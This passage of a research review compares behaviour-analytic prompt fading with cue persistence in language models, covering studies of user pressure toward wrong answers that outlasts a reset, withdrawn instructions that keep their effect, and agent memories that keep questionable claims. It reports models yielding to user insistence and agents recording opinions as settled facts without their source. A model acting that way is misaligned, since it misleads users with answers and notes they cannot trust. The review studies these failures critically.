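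If the explanation is right, an experimenter should be able to mislead the children. Giving them some unexpected attention during a bad period should start them asking, and leaving their first request unanswered in a good period should make them stop. Either change would have much less effect on children who were following the rhythm of the periods.

### Testing what controls a response

The simplest test is a probe trial, in which the teacher presents the task without the cue. Every trial in Touchette's procedure contained a short probe, because the boys saw the figures before the red cue appeared. Simultaneous prompting needs separate probes because its teaching trials leave no time to respond before the cue. An experimenter could similarly test a language-model agent by running it with and without a skill file, a written procedure loaded into its context, although none of these papers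 makes that comparison.

The teacher has to decide whether to reward a correct response on a probe. Rewarding it may teach the learner the task during the test, but if probes are never rewarded, the learner may stop responding to them. Mixing a few probes in among ordinary trials limits both problems but leaves the teacher with little data. A learner who fails five probes out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With 20 failures out of 20, the limit falls to about 14%.

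Probes can show that a behaviour survives without the cue, but they don't identify what has replaced it. Tiger and Hanley's children would have passed most probes. To find the new source of control, an experimenter has to change one feature of the situation at a time. For the girl with the iPad, that could mean keeping the toys out of reach but bringing in a new therapist, then bringing back the old therapist and moving the button. If she stopped asking only when the button moved, its position had been controlling part of the response.

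One useful feature to vary in a request is whether the learner wants the item. A child who always says "juice" when a therapist holds up a carton may be naming the carton or copying an old prompt. If the child has just had plenty of juice and still says it, thirst isn't controlling the word. Dawson and colleagues found that 22.1% of mand applications required learners not to ask when they had no reason to want the item, while no applications in functional communication training did. In 77.9% of mand applications, researchers checked in some way that the request matched what the learner wanted, compared with 7.6% in functional communication training.

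This could cause trouble, Dawson and colleagues suggest, because therapists in functional communication training usually take an item away and prompt the request immediately, assuming the learner wants it back. If the learner doesn't want it at that moment, prompting and rewarding the request may teach them to make it in response to something irrelevant in the room. The assumption is often reasonable, because in 97.2% of applications the researchers had tested experimentally what the learner was getting from the harmful behaviour. But wants change from minute to minute, so an earlier test can't show what the learner wants now.

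Changing one feature at a time can also miss control by a combination of features. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises behaviour-analytic research, describes a 1991 experiment that tested which pictures had come to control the word "please" in four learners. One learner said it only when the experimenters showed single items, and two said it only when they showed pairs. The fourth lost the response before the testing finished. An experimenter who tested only single items would have wrongly concluded that the two learners who responded to pairs had lost the word.

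Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five features that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and testing each one ten times would take 320 trials, during which the learner would keep learning. So experimenters have to guess which combinations matter, and the most obvious place to start is the arrangement used in training.

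## When a conversation keeps an effect that the user has withdrawn

When a therapist stops saying "Press the button", the learner no longer hears the cue, but a sentence typed to a language model stays in the context and is part of the input for every later reply. If the user then writes "ignore what I said earlier", the original cue remains in the input alongside a new one that conflicts with it.

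### Pressing a wrong answer, then taking it back

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured how well such a request works. The experiment used seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. This gave 14 pairs of a model and a test.

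For each question, Shnaidman picked one wrong answer at random for the user to push. In the paper's example, the question is whether toads are frogs. The right answer is yes, but the user insists that they are different species. In the full procedure, the user pushes the wrong answer over three turns, saying first that it might be right, then that they are pretty sure of it, and then that it is definitely correct. The model answers each time. The user then suggests that the model could ignore this preference, and finally asks it to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge only.

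Shnaidman recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer's letter and calculated a "hysteresis gap", named after the physicists' term for an effect that outlasts its cause:

gap = P(pushed answer after the reset) − P(same answer in a clean context)

On average, the models gave the pushed answer a probability of 0.101 in a clean context and 0.404 after the reset, a gap of 0.303. The gap after neutral conversations of the same length was −0.007, so length doesn't explain the effect.

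The gap of 0.303 is the numerator of the residue formula. At the height of the pressure, the pushed answer had an average probability of about 0.85, so the residue is 0.303 / (0.85 − 0.10), or about 0.4. This calculation is the report's own, and it applies the definition slightly loosely because the cue is still in the context. The pairs behind the average also differ widely, as these five show.

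| Model and test | Clean | Under pressure | After reset | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.126 | 0.852 | 0.068 | −0.08 |

All seven models had a larger gap on MMLU-Pro than on TruthfulQA, probably because they knew fewer of the answers. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, got 76% of the TruthfulQA questions right in a clean context but only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions. A model that is unsure of the right answer is less likely to return to it once the user stops pushing.

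The effect persisted even when the pushed answer was implausible to the model. In the third of cases where it was least plausible, the pushed answer's average probability was 0.0001 in a clean context and 0.23 after the pressure and the reset.

Even a single mention of a wrong answer had some effect. The gap was 0.165 when the earlier text said that some people mention the answer, and 0.072 when it called the answer unsupported or incorrect. Shnaidman correctly concludes that mere exposure can't explain the full gap of 0.303. But the comparison doesn't show that the user's insistence explains the rest, because the pressured conversations also repeated the answer more often and usually led the model to give it.

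A model that keeps choosing B may be repeating the letter or the answer that B stood for. In another test, Shnaidman separated the two much as a behaviour analyst would, by changing one feature at a time. The test shuffled the letters for the smallest Qwen model but left the pressure in the context. The model chose the old letter about as often as chance would predict, but it chose the pushed answer under its new letter 55% of the time on TruthfulQA and 60% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 73% and 81% without the shuffle. The content of the answer therefore controlled most of the behaviour, though keeping the old letter seems to have strengthened the effect.

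The seven models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's assistants. Shnaidman also found weaker and less consistent effects in exploratory runs with open-ended answers.

### Retracting a claim and deleting it

Shnaidman then compared ways of undoing the pressure. A pair counted as recovered only if five averages were close to their clean values. For example, the gap had to be within 0.025 of zero, and accuracy could be no more than one percentage point below the clean level.

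| What happened before the final question | Pressure still in the context? | Pairs recovered, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for a reset | Yes | 2 |
| The user said the earlier claim was wrong | Yes | 2 |
| The system prompt (the developer's instructions) warned against unsupported claims | Yes | 2 |
| The user asked the model to verify the answer first | Yes | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | No | 11 |
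| A restatement of the question replaced it, noting that the user's claims were excluded as unsupported | No | 12 |
| Shnaidman deleted the conversation | No | 14 |
| Shnaidman deleted it but kept the request to reset | No | 14 |

The verbal repairs look worse in the counts than in the gaps, because a pair could fail by a small margin or in the opposite direction. Llama-3.1-8B failed on TruthfulQA after the ordinary reset because it gave the pushed answer *less* probability than in a clean context. The perfect score for deletion is also less impressive than it looks, since the model then saw almost exactly the same text as in the clean condition. The more useful result is that a neutral summary usually worked. The summary mentioned that the conversation had covered some answer options, without identifying the one the user had pushed.

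For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the turns that applied pressure one at a time, starting with the most insistent. The average gap was 0.462 with all the turns in place, 0.408 without the most insistent, 0.278 with only the weakest left, and 0.001 with none. So 60% of the gap remained when the only pressure was a single remark that the wrong answer "might be" right. The procedure resembles fading, but each stage was a separate version of the conversation, so no model went through the stages in order.

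Adding trusted facts, taken from the test's own answers, to the final message also worked. Accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, although the pressure was still in the context. In behaviour-analytic terms, this is the effect of a strong new cue rather than a recovery from the old one. The average gap became −0.055 because the models were less likely to choose the pushed answer than if they had seen neither the pressure nor the facts.

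A similar problem arises when users withdraw instructions. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) calls it "revocation inertia". For example, a user might ban bullet points from a report and later lift the ban, but the model still avoids them. In a small stress test, models almost never broke rules that were still in force, but they relapsed into withdrawn ones at rates between 0.10 and 0.65, not counting cases where they only mentioned a withdrawn rule. *StateWise* (2026) reports that the same line of work found that the rate for a model with 8 billion weights rose from 0.01 to 0.40 as the number of rules grew.

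A model can also record a withdrawal correctly and still behave as if it hadn't happened. *StateWise* describes a Llama model trained to keep a written list of the current rules and mark those the user had withdrawn. The list was right on 92% of turns of the kind used in training, yet the model followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as it had before training. The list may have contributed to this, because writing down that a rule no longer applies repeats the rule. In Shnaidman's experiment, even a mention that labelled an answer as wrong made the model more likely to choose it.

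### How earlier replies carry a behaviour

The weights are the same in a clean conversation and a pressured one, so the difference in behaviour has to come from the text. In Shnaidman's experiment, that text contained both the user's claims and the model's own answers, many of which were wrong. Shnaidman says the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

A model writes one token at a time. For each new token, it gives every earlier token in the context a weight, called attention, and draws most on those with the largest weights. In the text that models learn from, patterns usually continue. If a transcript contains three short, pessimistic replies by the same speaker, the next will probably be short and pessimistic too. The model's own mistakes can also set a pattern.

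*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* reports attention patterns that look like this sort of copying. When a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, it gave unusually high weight to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. As conversations grew longer, the share of attention on the model's own replies increased, while the share on the user's messages stayed about the same.

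If old replies hold an agent back, removing them should help. The experimenters tested this on eight tasks, including mazes, online shopping and household chores in a simulated home. They compared keeping the whole conversation, keeping the last six rounds, and letting it grow to 12 rounds before cutting it back to one round.

| Model | Everything kept | Last six rounds | Cut from 12 rounds to one |
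|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

The figures are average scores across the tasks. In the maze, Qwen3-8B scored 39 with the full history and 83 with the periodic cuts. But GPT-4o-mini did better at the household chores and the shopping with the full history, presumably because it needed information from earlier in the task. The cuts removed the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, so these scores alone can't show that imitation was the cause.

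The experimenters also trained the models to resist the habit. They asked a model to choose an action twice in the same situation, once with a long history and once with a short one, then trained it to prefer the choice it had made with the short history. The training changed 0.4% of the weights. Qwen3-8B's average with the periodic cuts rose from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama's only from 59.2 to 59.8.

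In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user corrects a problem after the model has begun solving it. They gave models problems with wrong figures and supplied the right ones over the following turns. In other conversations, the user only added information, one piece at a time. To focus on failures caused by the conversation, they selected problems that a model usually solved when it got all the correct information at once.

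Another model, GPT-4o, then judged where each failure started. It traced 70–90% of them to earlier replies, which were either wrong or had set up a line of reasoning that no longer fitted. The final replies usually followed the previous ones closely, about as often when the result was right as when it was wrong. This suggests that the models were continuing their earlier reasoning without checking whether it still applied. GPT-4o's judgements are weaker evidence than an experiment, since a final reply can resemble the previous one simply because both address the same problem.

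A cleaner method keeps the user's messages and removes only the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) does this by replacing each earlier reply with a short placeholder. Making the same change to Shnaidman's conversations would show how much of the gap remains when the context includes the user's claims but not the model's wrong answers to them.

### Separating habit from similar questions

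*Old Habits Die Hard* measures how often a behaviour persists from one reply to the next. Its framework, History-Echoes, sorts each reply into one of two states, such as refusing or complying. It then adds the probability that a model refuses again after refusing to the probability that it complies again after complying. If the previous reply makes no difference, the sum is 1.

On one set of harmful requests, the three open models refused again 90% of the time and complied again 67% of the time, which add up to 1.57. After complying, they refused the other 33% of the time, so a refusal made another refusal 57 percentage points more likely than compliance did. This difference is the part of the sum above 1. It was 59 points on a second set of harmful requests, 33 and 14 on two tests of sycophancy (agreeing with the user), and 13 and 12 on two tests of factual questions.

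However, the experimenters had placed similar questions next to each other. If one question is about how to make a weapon and the next is closely related, a model may refuse both even if it has no memory of the first. The scores above can't distinguish a habit from the effect of similar questions.

The paper includes a better test, run on Llama-3.1-8B, that holds the question fixed and varies what the model did just before it. Adding up the paper's figures in the same way gives differences of only 17 and 5 points for the two sets of harmful requests, and 10 points on average over all six datasets, compared with 31 in the main results. The main results average three models and use a different selection of questions, so the size of the drop is approximate. Still, the drop suggests that much of the apparent persistence of refusals came from the order of the questions.

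The same problem affects the finding that carry-over fades when a conversation jumps between topics. Shuffling the questions makes a conversation less coherent, but it also separates similar questions, which would lower the score even if earlier replies had no effect. The problem also affects the differences for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were between −1 and 40 points on the four datasets used to test them.

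*Old Habits Die Hard* also examines the open models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token to choose the next one. The states for refusing and complying were further apart than those for correct and incorrect factual answers. Across models and datasets, greater separation correlated with more persistence, at 0.78. But when the experimenters shuffled the topics, persistence fell while the states stayed just as far apart, so the separation can't produce the persistence by itself.

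### How quickly a prompt's direct influence fades

An instruction can lose influence even if no one deletes it. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this loss in hidden states. The title refers to the idea that a black hole keeps almost no detail about the matter that formed it.

Xiang gave a model two different prompts, such as two sentences that differed in one word, and followed both with the same passage of human-written text. Because the passage was identical, any difference between the hidden states had to come from the prompts. This difference shrank roughly as a power of the distance from the prompt:

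difference after t tokens ∝ t^−α

A larger α means faster fading. Beyond the first layers of trained models, α was typically about 0.55 to 0.7. If α is 0.6, the difference at 1,000 tokens is (1,000 / 10)^−0.6, or about 6%, of the difference at 10 tokens. It would be about 8% if α were 0.55 and 4% if α were 0.7. These percentages describe the model's internal numbers, not the chance that it still follows an instruction.

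Most of the fading comes from competition for attention. Suppose a prompt has 25 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly. After another 75 tokens, the prompt gets a quarter of the attention, and after 975 it gets 2.5%. If this were the only effect, α would approach 1 in a long text. But the fading is slowed by an indirect route that Xiang calls relay, in which tokens just after the prompt absorb some information about it and later tokens can pick it up from them.

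Relay is strong in a model with random weights (α was only about 0.2 to 0.5), and training weakens it. The size of the difference between the prompts hardly affected how fast its effect faded. In the smallest trained model, the effect faded about as fast when the prompts were two unrelated sentences as when they differed by one word.

To test the explanation, Xiang increased the attention that later tokens paid to the prompt. This lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25 in a deep layer of the same model, but it also made the model 16% worse at predicting text by a standard measure. An equally strong boost to some of the text after the prompt lowered α only to 0.53. The difference supports the view that dilution causes much of the fading.

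Xiang also proves an upper bound. For a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers, the difference shrinks at least as fast as a constant times P(log t)^(L−1)/t, provided that attention scores are bounded and certain internal values stay away from zero. The constant is very large in trained models. Xiang estimates, for a few early layers, that a 25-token prompt would need hundreds of millions of further tokens before the bound restricted the difference, but these models can read only about 2,000. The bound describes the very long run, so the measured values of α neither confirm nor contradict it.

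The models had between 160 million and 1.5 billion weights, and those used to measure α had no training as assistants. An assistant learns to keep following instructions given at the start of a conversation, so its α could well be different. Most of the passages were also unrelated to the prompts. In a preliminary run with text the model had written itself, α was within 0.1 of the value for human-written text.

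### What the generated text retains

When a model writes its own continuation, the prompt can also leave traces in the text. Xiang let two small models write freely from pairs of prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify, from a short stretch of text, which prompt had come first. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in detail, wording or genre. When the prompts differed in language, it still identified the right one 81% of the time for one model and 84% for the other, where guessing would give 50%.

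The direct trace of the language faded at about the same rate as other traces, so a lasting memory in the hidden states is unlikely to explain this result. Xiang proposes that a French prompt makes the first words French, and those words make the next ones French. This chain sometimes broke in one model, where between 4 and 11 of every 32 texts switched language partway through, mostly to Chinese, which that model tended to write by default. The test used only three scenes. It shows that the generated text maintained the language, but because the prompt was still in the context, it doesn't show that the text could have done so without the prompt.

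An instruction about language can also fail while it is still in the context. Xiang told a Qwen assistant with 500 million parameters to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. Only 31% of its answers were entirely in French, compared with 84% for a version three times the size. Increasing the smaller model's attention to the instruction raised its figure to 94%.

The existing text of a conversation may be unusually effective at keeping it in the same language, because almost every word shows which language is in use. A pessimistic persona shows in only some sentences, and a ban on bullet points leaves no mark in a paragraph that wouldn't have had any. This could help explain why the persona described at the start of this report collapsed when its instruction left the context, even though many in-character replies remained. Nobody seems to have compared such behaviours directly.

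### Deleting the instruction but keeping the replies

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens when a persona drops out of the system prompt but stays in the conversation. This first happened by accident to an agent with a persona called Paul. After an ordinary greeting, the agent talked about Paul as somebody else and denied that it could communicate with the user through Discord, a chat service. The agent still had access to the information about Paul, but it no longer took itself to be him. The paper argues that without the system prompt, whether a persona survives depends on what happens next in the conversation.

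*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) describes a more controlled test, though it covers topics and styles rather than instructions. Kaplanski had GPT-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps, and partway through inserted a passage to push it in a new direction. In one version, the model saw only its latest output at each step, and Kaplanski removed the passage after a single step but kept the model's response to it. Between 12% and 32% of these runs ended in a different group of texts from a matching run without the passage.

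That is a nearly ideal test of whether replies can carry an effect after the cue has gone, but the result is hard to interpret. Two runs can end differently by chance, as about 35% of undisturbed pairs did in another version of the loop. Without the corresponding figure for this version, we can't rule out that the 12–32% is mostly noise.

Kaplanski also compared loops that kept their full history with loops that kept only the last 12,000 characters, which usually no longer included the inserted passage. After an insertion of 400 tokens, about 50% of the runs with a full history moved away from their original group and were still outside it at the end, compared with 36% of the runs with a limited history. Keeping the passage made a lasting change more likely, but many runs stayed outside their original group after it had dropped out.

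*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* shows how information, rather than behaviour, can persist through several replies. In its example, a user says that they live in Paris, and the model can see only the last five messages. By the eighth message, the original statement is out of view, but the reply still reflects the user's location because the model can see the fourth message, which it wrote while the statement was visible. The paper concludes that a thorough deletion has to include every reply written with the statement in context, every reply written with one of those replies in context, and so on. In an ordinary conversation, this means deleting everything the model has written since the statement. The paper proposes a system that gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages for each reply, so that fewer replies depend on any one message.

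None of these experiments gradually shortens an instruction within a conversation, as the therapists did when they shortened "Press the button" until they said nothing. Shnaidman's staged removal comes closest. A direct test could start with an instruction such as "Answer in French, in two short sentences" and delete a few words before each new question. A second group of conversations would keep the full instruction until the point where the first group lost its last word, then lose it all at once.

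Fading should work differently in a language model than in a pigeon or a child. Terrace's birds changed during the fading steps, so two birds looking at the same key could behave differently if he had trained them differently. A model with fixed weights and no stored memory bases its next reply only on the text in its context, apart from chance. If gradual and abrupt withdrawal leave exactly the same questions and answers in that context, the model must therefore behave the same way after both. Gradual withdrawal could help only if the shortened instructions led to different replies, or more replies of the desired kind, before the last of the instruction disappeared. This is the report's own prediction, and an experimenter could test it by swapping the replies between the gradual and abrupt groups.

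## When an agent's memory preserves a reversed instruction

An instruction can affect the notes an agent stores, and those notes can influence its replies even after someone removes the instruction. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) calls this a ratchet, because reversing a change undoes less of it once it has spread into memory.

### Changing an agent's description and changing it back

Tallam tested the idea on an agent built with GPT-4.1-mini. The software loaded a short self-description into the agent's context. The original instruction was to be "careful, thorough, and uncertainty-aware", while in an edited version it was to be "concise, decisive, and action-oriented", with few caveats.

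The agent then advised on five risky decisions, such as whether to release a software fix after only brief testing. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each reply from 1 to 7 on how strongly it showed the edited style and how well it fitted the current self-description.

| Condition | Self-description | Memories | Edited style | Fit with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
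| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Stored under the edited description | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original, restored | The same memories, kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Tallam's ratio has the same form as the residue, with the control as the baseline:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two thirds of the shift remained after the reversal. On the judge's other scores, 65% of the shift remained for favouring action over deliberation, and 94% remained for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty.

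Five tasks are too few to show how general the effect is, but an average difference of 3.4 points is too large to have come from only one or two of them. The judge is a bigger concern because it was shown the current self-description beside each reply, and a blunt answer may seem blunter next to a request for care. Showing the judge only the task and the reply would avoid this problem.

### The memories were also a cue

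The agent built up its memories from five messages that rewarded speed. One asked it to remember that speed and momentum mattered more to the team than completeness, and another told it to begin with what to do, not with caveats. The agent decided whether to store each exchange.

These messages asked for almost the same behaviour as the edited description. The agent therefore had two cues, and Tallam withdrew only one, like a therapist who stops saying "Press the button" but leaves a card with those words on the table. The agent may have been following its users' recorded wishes.

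The most important missing comparison is the proper clean baseline, an agent that received the same five messages but kept the original description throughout. If that agent also scored 5.4, the edited description would have left no residue. If it scored 3.0, the residue would be (5.4 − 3.0) / (7.0 − 3.0), or 0.6, and the edited description would probably have changed what the agent stored.

Another useful condition would restore the description and clear the memory. The model's input should then match the control's, so the score should return to about 2.0. A higher score would suggest that something else remained, such as a leftover file. A condition with unrelated notes of the same length would show whether any extra text makes the agent more decisive.

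### A follow-up with neutral memories

In a follow-up, Tallam replaced the messages about speed with 50 short, prewritten technical questions and answers. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered ten tasks three times in each of the four conditions, for a total of 240 replies.

Tallam represented each reply as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures a text's meaning. A reply's drift was one minus the cosine similarity between its embedding and the embedding of the control reply to the same task. The ratio was the drift after the reversal divided by the drift with the edited description and the memories.

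| Model | Drift, edit only | Drift, edit and memory | Drift, reverted | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.784 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 | 0.796 |

Tallam calculated a ratio for each pair of replies and averaged the ratios, so the last column differs slightly from the ratio of the average drifts. The lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals were 0.719 and 0.744, well above the threshold of 0.30 that Tallam had set two days before the run.

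These ratios are not comparable with the earlier 0.68, because drift measures how far a reply moves from the control, not whether it becomes more decisive. A second measure, based on how many characters differed, gave ratios above 0.9, but it depends heavily on reply length. GPT-4o-mini's replies averaged 1,580 characters in the control and 575 after the reversal. Tallam suggests that the short answers in memory encouraged short replies.

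A more basic problem with the follow-up is that Tallam fixed the 50 items in advance, so the edited description could not influence them. After the reversal, the model's input contained the original description and those items, just as it would for an agent that had the same memories but had never had the edited description. Against that baseline, the edit left no residue, and the ratios show only how much 50 unrelated questions and answers can alter a reply. This is the report's reading. Tallam concludes that something persists after the reversal, but says the experiment cannot show whether stored memory is responsible or any change to the context would have the same effect.

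Tallam planned a larger study of 2,700 replies, with two new conditions. One restores the description and clears the memory, and the other replaces the memory with irrelevant filler of the same length. Tallam notes that the first condition would give a model the same input as the control, so its drift should be close to zero almost automatically. The filler condition is more informative because it would show whether the content of the memories matters. But testing the ratchet also requires memories that an agent wrote itself, some under the edited description and some under the original. No results from the larger study seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

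*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no memories, neutral memories, and memories that suggested a personal trait. In one scenario, the memories described a user who skimmed novels, and the agent had to choose how thoroughly to check a large product catalogue before merging it. "Quick" was a bad choice regardless of how the user liked to read.

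Across eight models, memories of this kind moved between 38% and 83% of the important settings to worse values. Neutral memories moved 5–12%, so a memory's content can matter far more than its presence. The experimenters had refined the 105 scenarios to produce as much of the effect as possible, so the rates are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. Some of the effect came from wording shared by the memory and the setting, such as "quick". When the experimenters gave each scenario memories written for a different scenario, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

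### Notes that agents write themselves

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, let agents decide what to record. They ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user made a questionable claim during a five-turn chat. The experimenters then erased the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new chat, so the claim could reach the new chat only through the agent's own notes.

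In one task, a user insisted that discarding belongings was never right and recommended a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent recorded this as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, and the agent advised the clients to catalogue everything they owned.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. The second figure is a baseline, since a model may agree with a claim it has never seen. The agents chose when to save, however, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. For example, a model that agrees easily might also take more notes. The difference was 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task and 25.3 between runs with the same model and program. Neither comparison replaces random assignment, but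 together they make it unlikely that the choice of tasks or models explains most of the gap.

Newer models failed much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But notes still had a large effect. The newest models from four developers failed in 40.8% of runs with a saved claim and 16.8% of runs without one, a gap of 24.0 points. Their predecessors failed in 75.9% and 47.3%, a gap of 28.6 points.

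Agents also changed the claims as they recorded them. In 38.8% of runs, the agent stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact. In 25.0%, it left out where the claim came from. A later reader of such a note might not realise that it began as a remark in a conversation.

### Correcting a note and deleting it

Mao and colleagues tried several ways of undoing the effect with one model, MiniMax-M3. The table gives failure rates for new questions on the same subject as the claim.

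| What the user did after the first chat | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Took the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Asked the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Told the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

For comparison, this model failed in 30.0% and 32.6% of all runs where it had saved nothing. Requests to change the note seem to have removed most of its effect, yet about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two requests. The agent may have recorded the correction alongside the claim. If so, the correction acted as a new cue that opposed the old one, as the trusted facts did in Shnaidman's experiment.

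A strong instruction not to save the claim also reduced failures, and the drop in saved claims seems to explain only part of the reduction. In Hermes-Agent, the share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. The published rates imply that the model failed in about 53% of runs with a saved claim, 23 points more than in runs without one. Given that gap, the 8.6-point drop in saved claims should have reduced failures by about two points, but they fell by six. The agent also presented fewer of the claims it still saved as settled, which may account for some of the difference.

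*Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a more favourable result, that memory systems readily incorporate users' retractions. Timing may explain the difference. In its conversations, a user could withdraw a claim after the assistant objected, so a memory system could store the retraction along with the original claim. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the agent had already written its note when the instruction was reversed.

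An old note can also outweigh a newer instruction. In *TEPA* (2026), the experimenters reversed a user's preferences and gave the agent feedback about the change. An agent with no long-term memory succeeded 83.7% of the time, while one whose memory only added entries succeeded 13.8% of the time. The old entries were still relevant to the user's questions, so the software kept retrieving them. A system that revoked outdated entries performed about as well overall as the agent with no long-term memory.

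A preference withdrawn in one context may still apply in another, so revoking it everywhere can go too far. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested file-based memory and found that it helped an assistant follow changes over time but did not help it keep work and personal preferences apart.

Deleting a note may not be enough if the software has already summarised it. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) describes an agent that stores a message containing a private code and later writes a summary that repeats the code. Deleting the message leaves the code in the summary, where a later conversation can use it. An experimenter who restores a description and clears the agent's memory therefore has to clear the summaries too. Otherwise, any behaviour that remains could be mistaken for the result of a change in the weights.

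### Habits learned from experience

A note can preserve a claim or a preference, but it may preserve a habit less well. ImplicitMemBench, by Qin and colleagues, tests three kinds of learning from experience. Each test has a learning phase, a distraction and a final task.

- **Procedures.** A model learns an unfamiliar rule, such as a command whose inputs go in reverse order, from one to three examples. After 10 to 15 turns of misleading but related conversation, it has to apply the rule correctly at the first attempt.
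- **Priming.** This is the creative task that follows either a vivid passage or a technical one. A judge looks for traces of the vivid theme.
- **Conditioning.** Over four turns, a signal accompanies a bad result, as when a tool fails whenever a user says "run diagnostics". After two unrelated turns, the user says it again, and the model has to avoid the tool or warn the user.

| Model | Procedures | Conditioning | Priming | Overall |
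|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 55.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score of the 17 models. Qin and colleagues report that five doctoral students scored 100% on all three kinds of test. The overall score is hard to interpret because the priming score measures how strongly an irrelevant passage influenced the model, so a higher number isn't clearly better. The published scale for the priming score also stops at 95, so it is unclear what a human score of 100% means.

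These scores measure resistance to distraction, because the text that taught the habits apparently stayed in the context. In preliminary tests of procedures, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 50.1% as the distraction grew from about 200 tokens to 500. Extending it to 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 49.5%.

Qin and colleagues also tested stored memory, first by selecting and saving the key information for each task by hand. For DeepSeek-R1, this raised the priming score from 49.9 to 75.4 and hardly changed the conditioning and procedure scores. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, conditioning rose from 35.7 to 76.0 and procedures from 50.7 to 62.0, while priming fell from 44.1 to 30.0. MEM1, a memory-equipped agent based on the same Qwen model, scored 63.0 on conditioning but 27.0 on procedures. A brief record of a past failure may be enough to prevent another, whereas a procedure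 can go wrong if the record omits a single step.

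## Training on prompted behaviour with the prompt deleted

A stored note preserves a cue's effect by putting text back into the context. Training, for example by context distillation, can preserve the effect without that text.

### The procedure and its objective

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Collect a set of tasks, such as questions from users.
2. Add the cue to each task and record the model's answers.
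3. Delete the cue, leaving only the tasks and the answers.
4. Train the model to produce each answer from the task alone.

The model that can see the cue is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. They often start with the same weights. If the cue is a prompt, the aim is

p_new(answer | task) ≈ p_old(answer | prompt, task)

The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

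KL = Σ p_old(answer | prompt, task) × log [p_old(answer | prompt, task) / p_new(answer | task)]

The sum covers every possible answer, and it is zero only if the student gives each answer the same probability as the teacher. Developers can't list every answer, so they estimate the sum from a sample, token by token.

The assistant in this report's first invented example gave brief answers 85% of the time with an instruction and 5% without it. If we count only whether an answer is brief, the divergence before training is 2.13. If training raises the rate without the instruction to 65%, the divergence falls to 0.10, which is 95% of the way to zero. But the residue is only 0.75, so a quarter of the instruction's effect is missing. The divergence can therefore be small even when users would notice the difference.

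Many developers use a simpler version, in which they train the student on the recorded answers as if these were correct text. With enough answers, the ideal result is the same. But if the developer first discards the answers that failed, the student imitates only the teacher's successes and can do better than the teacher.

### Early versions

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their cue was a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant. Removing it freed about 6,000 of the 8,192 tokens in the models' context, assuming a typical ratio of tokens to words.

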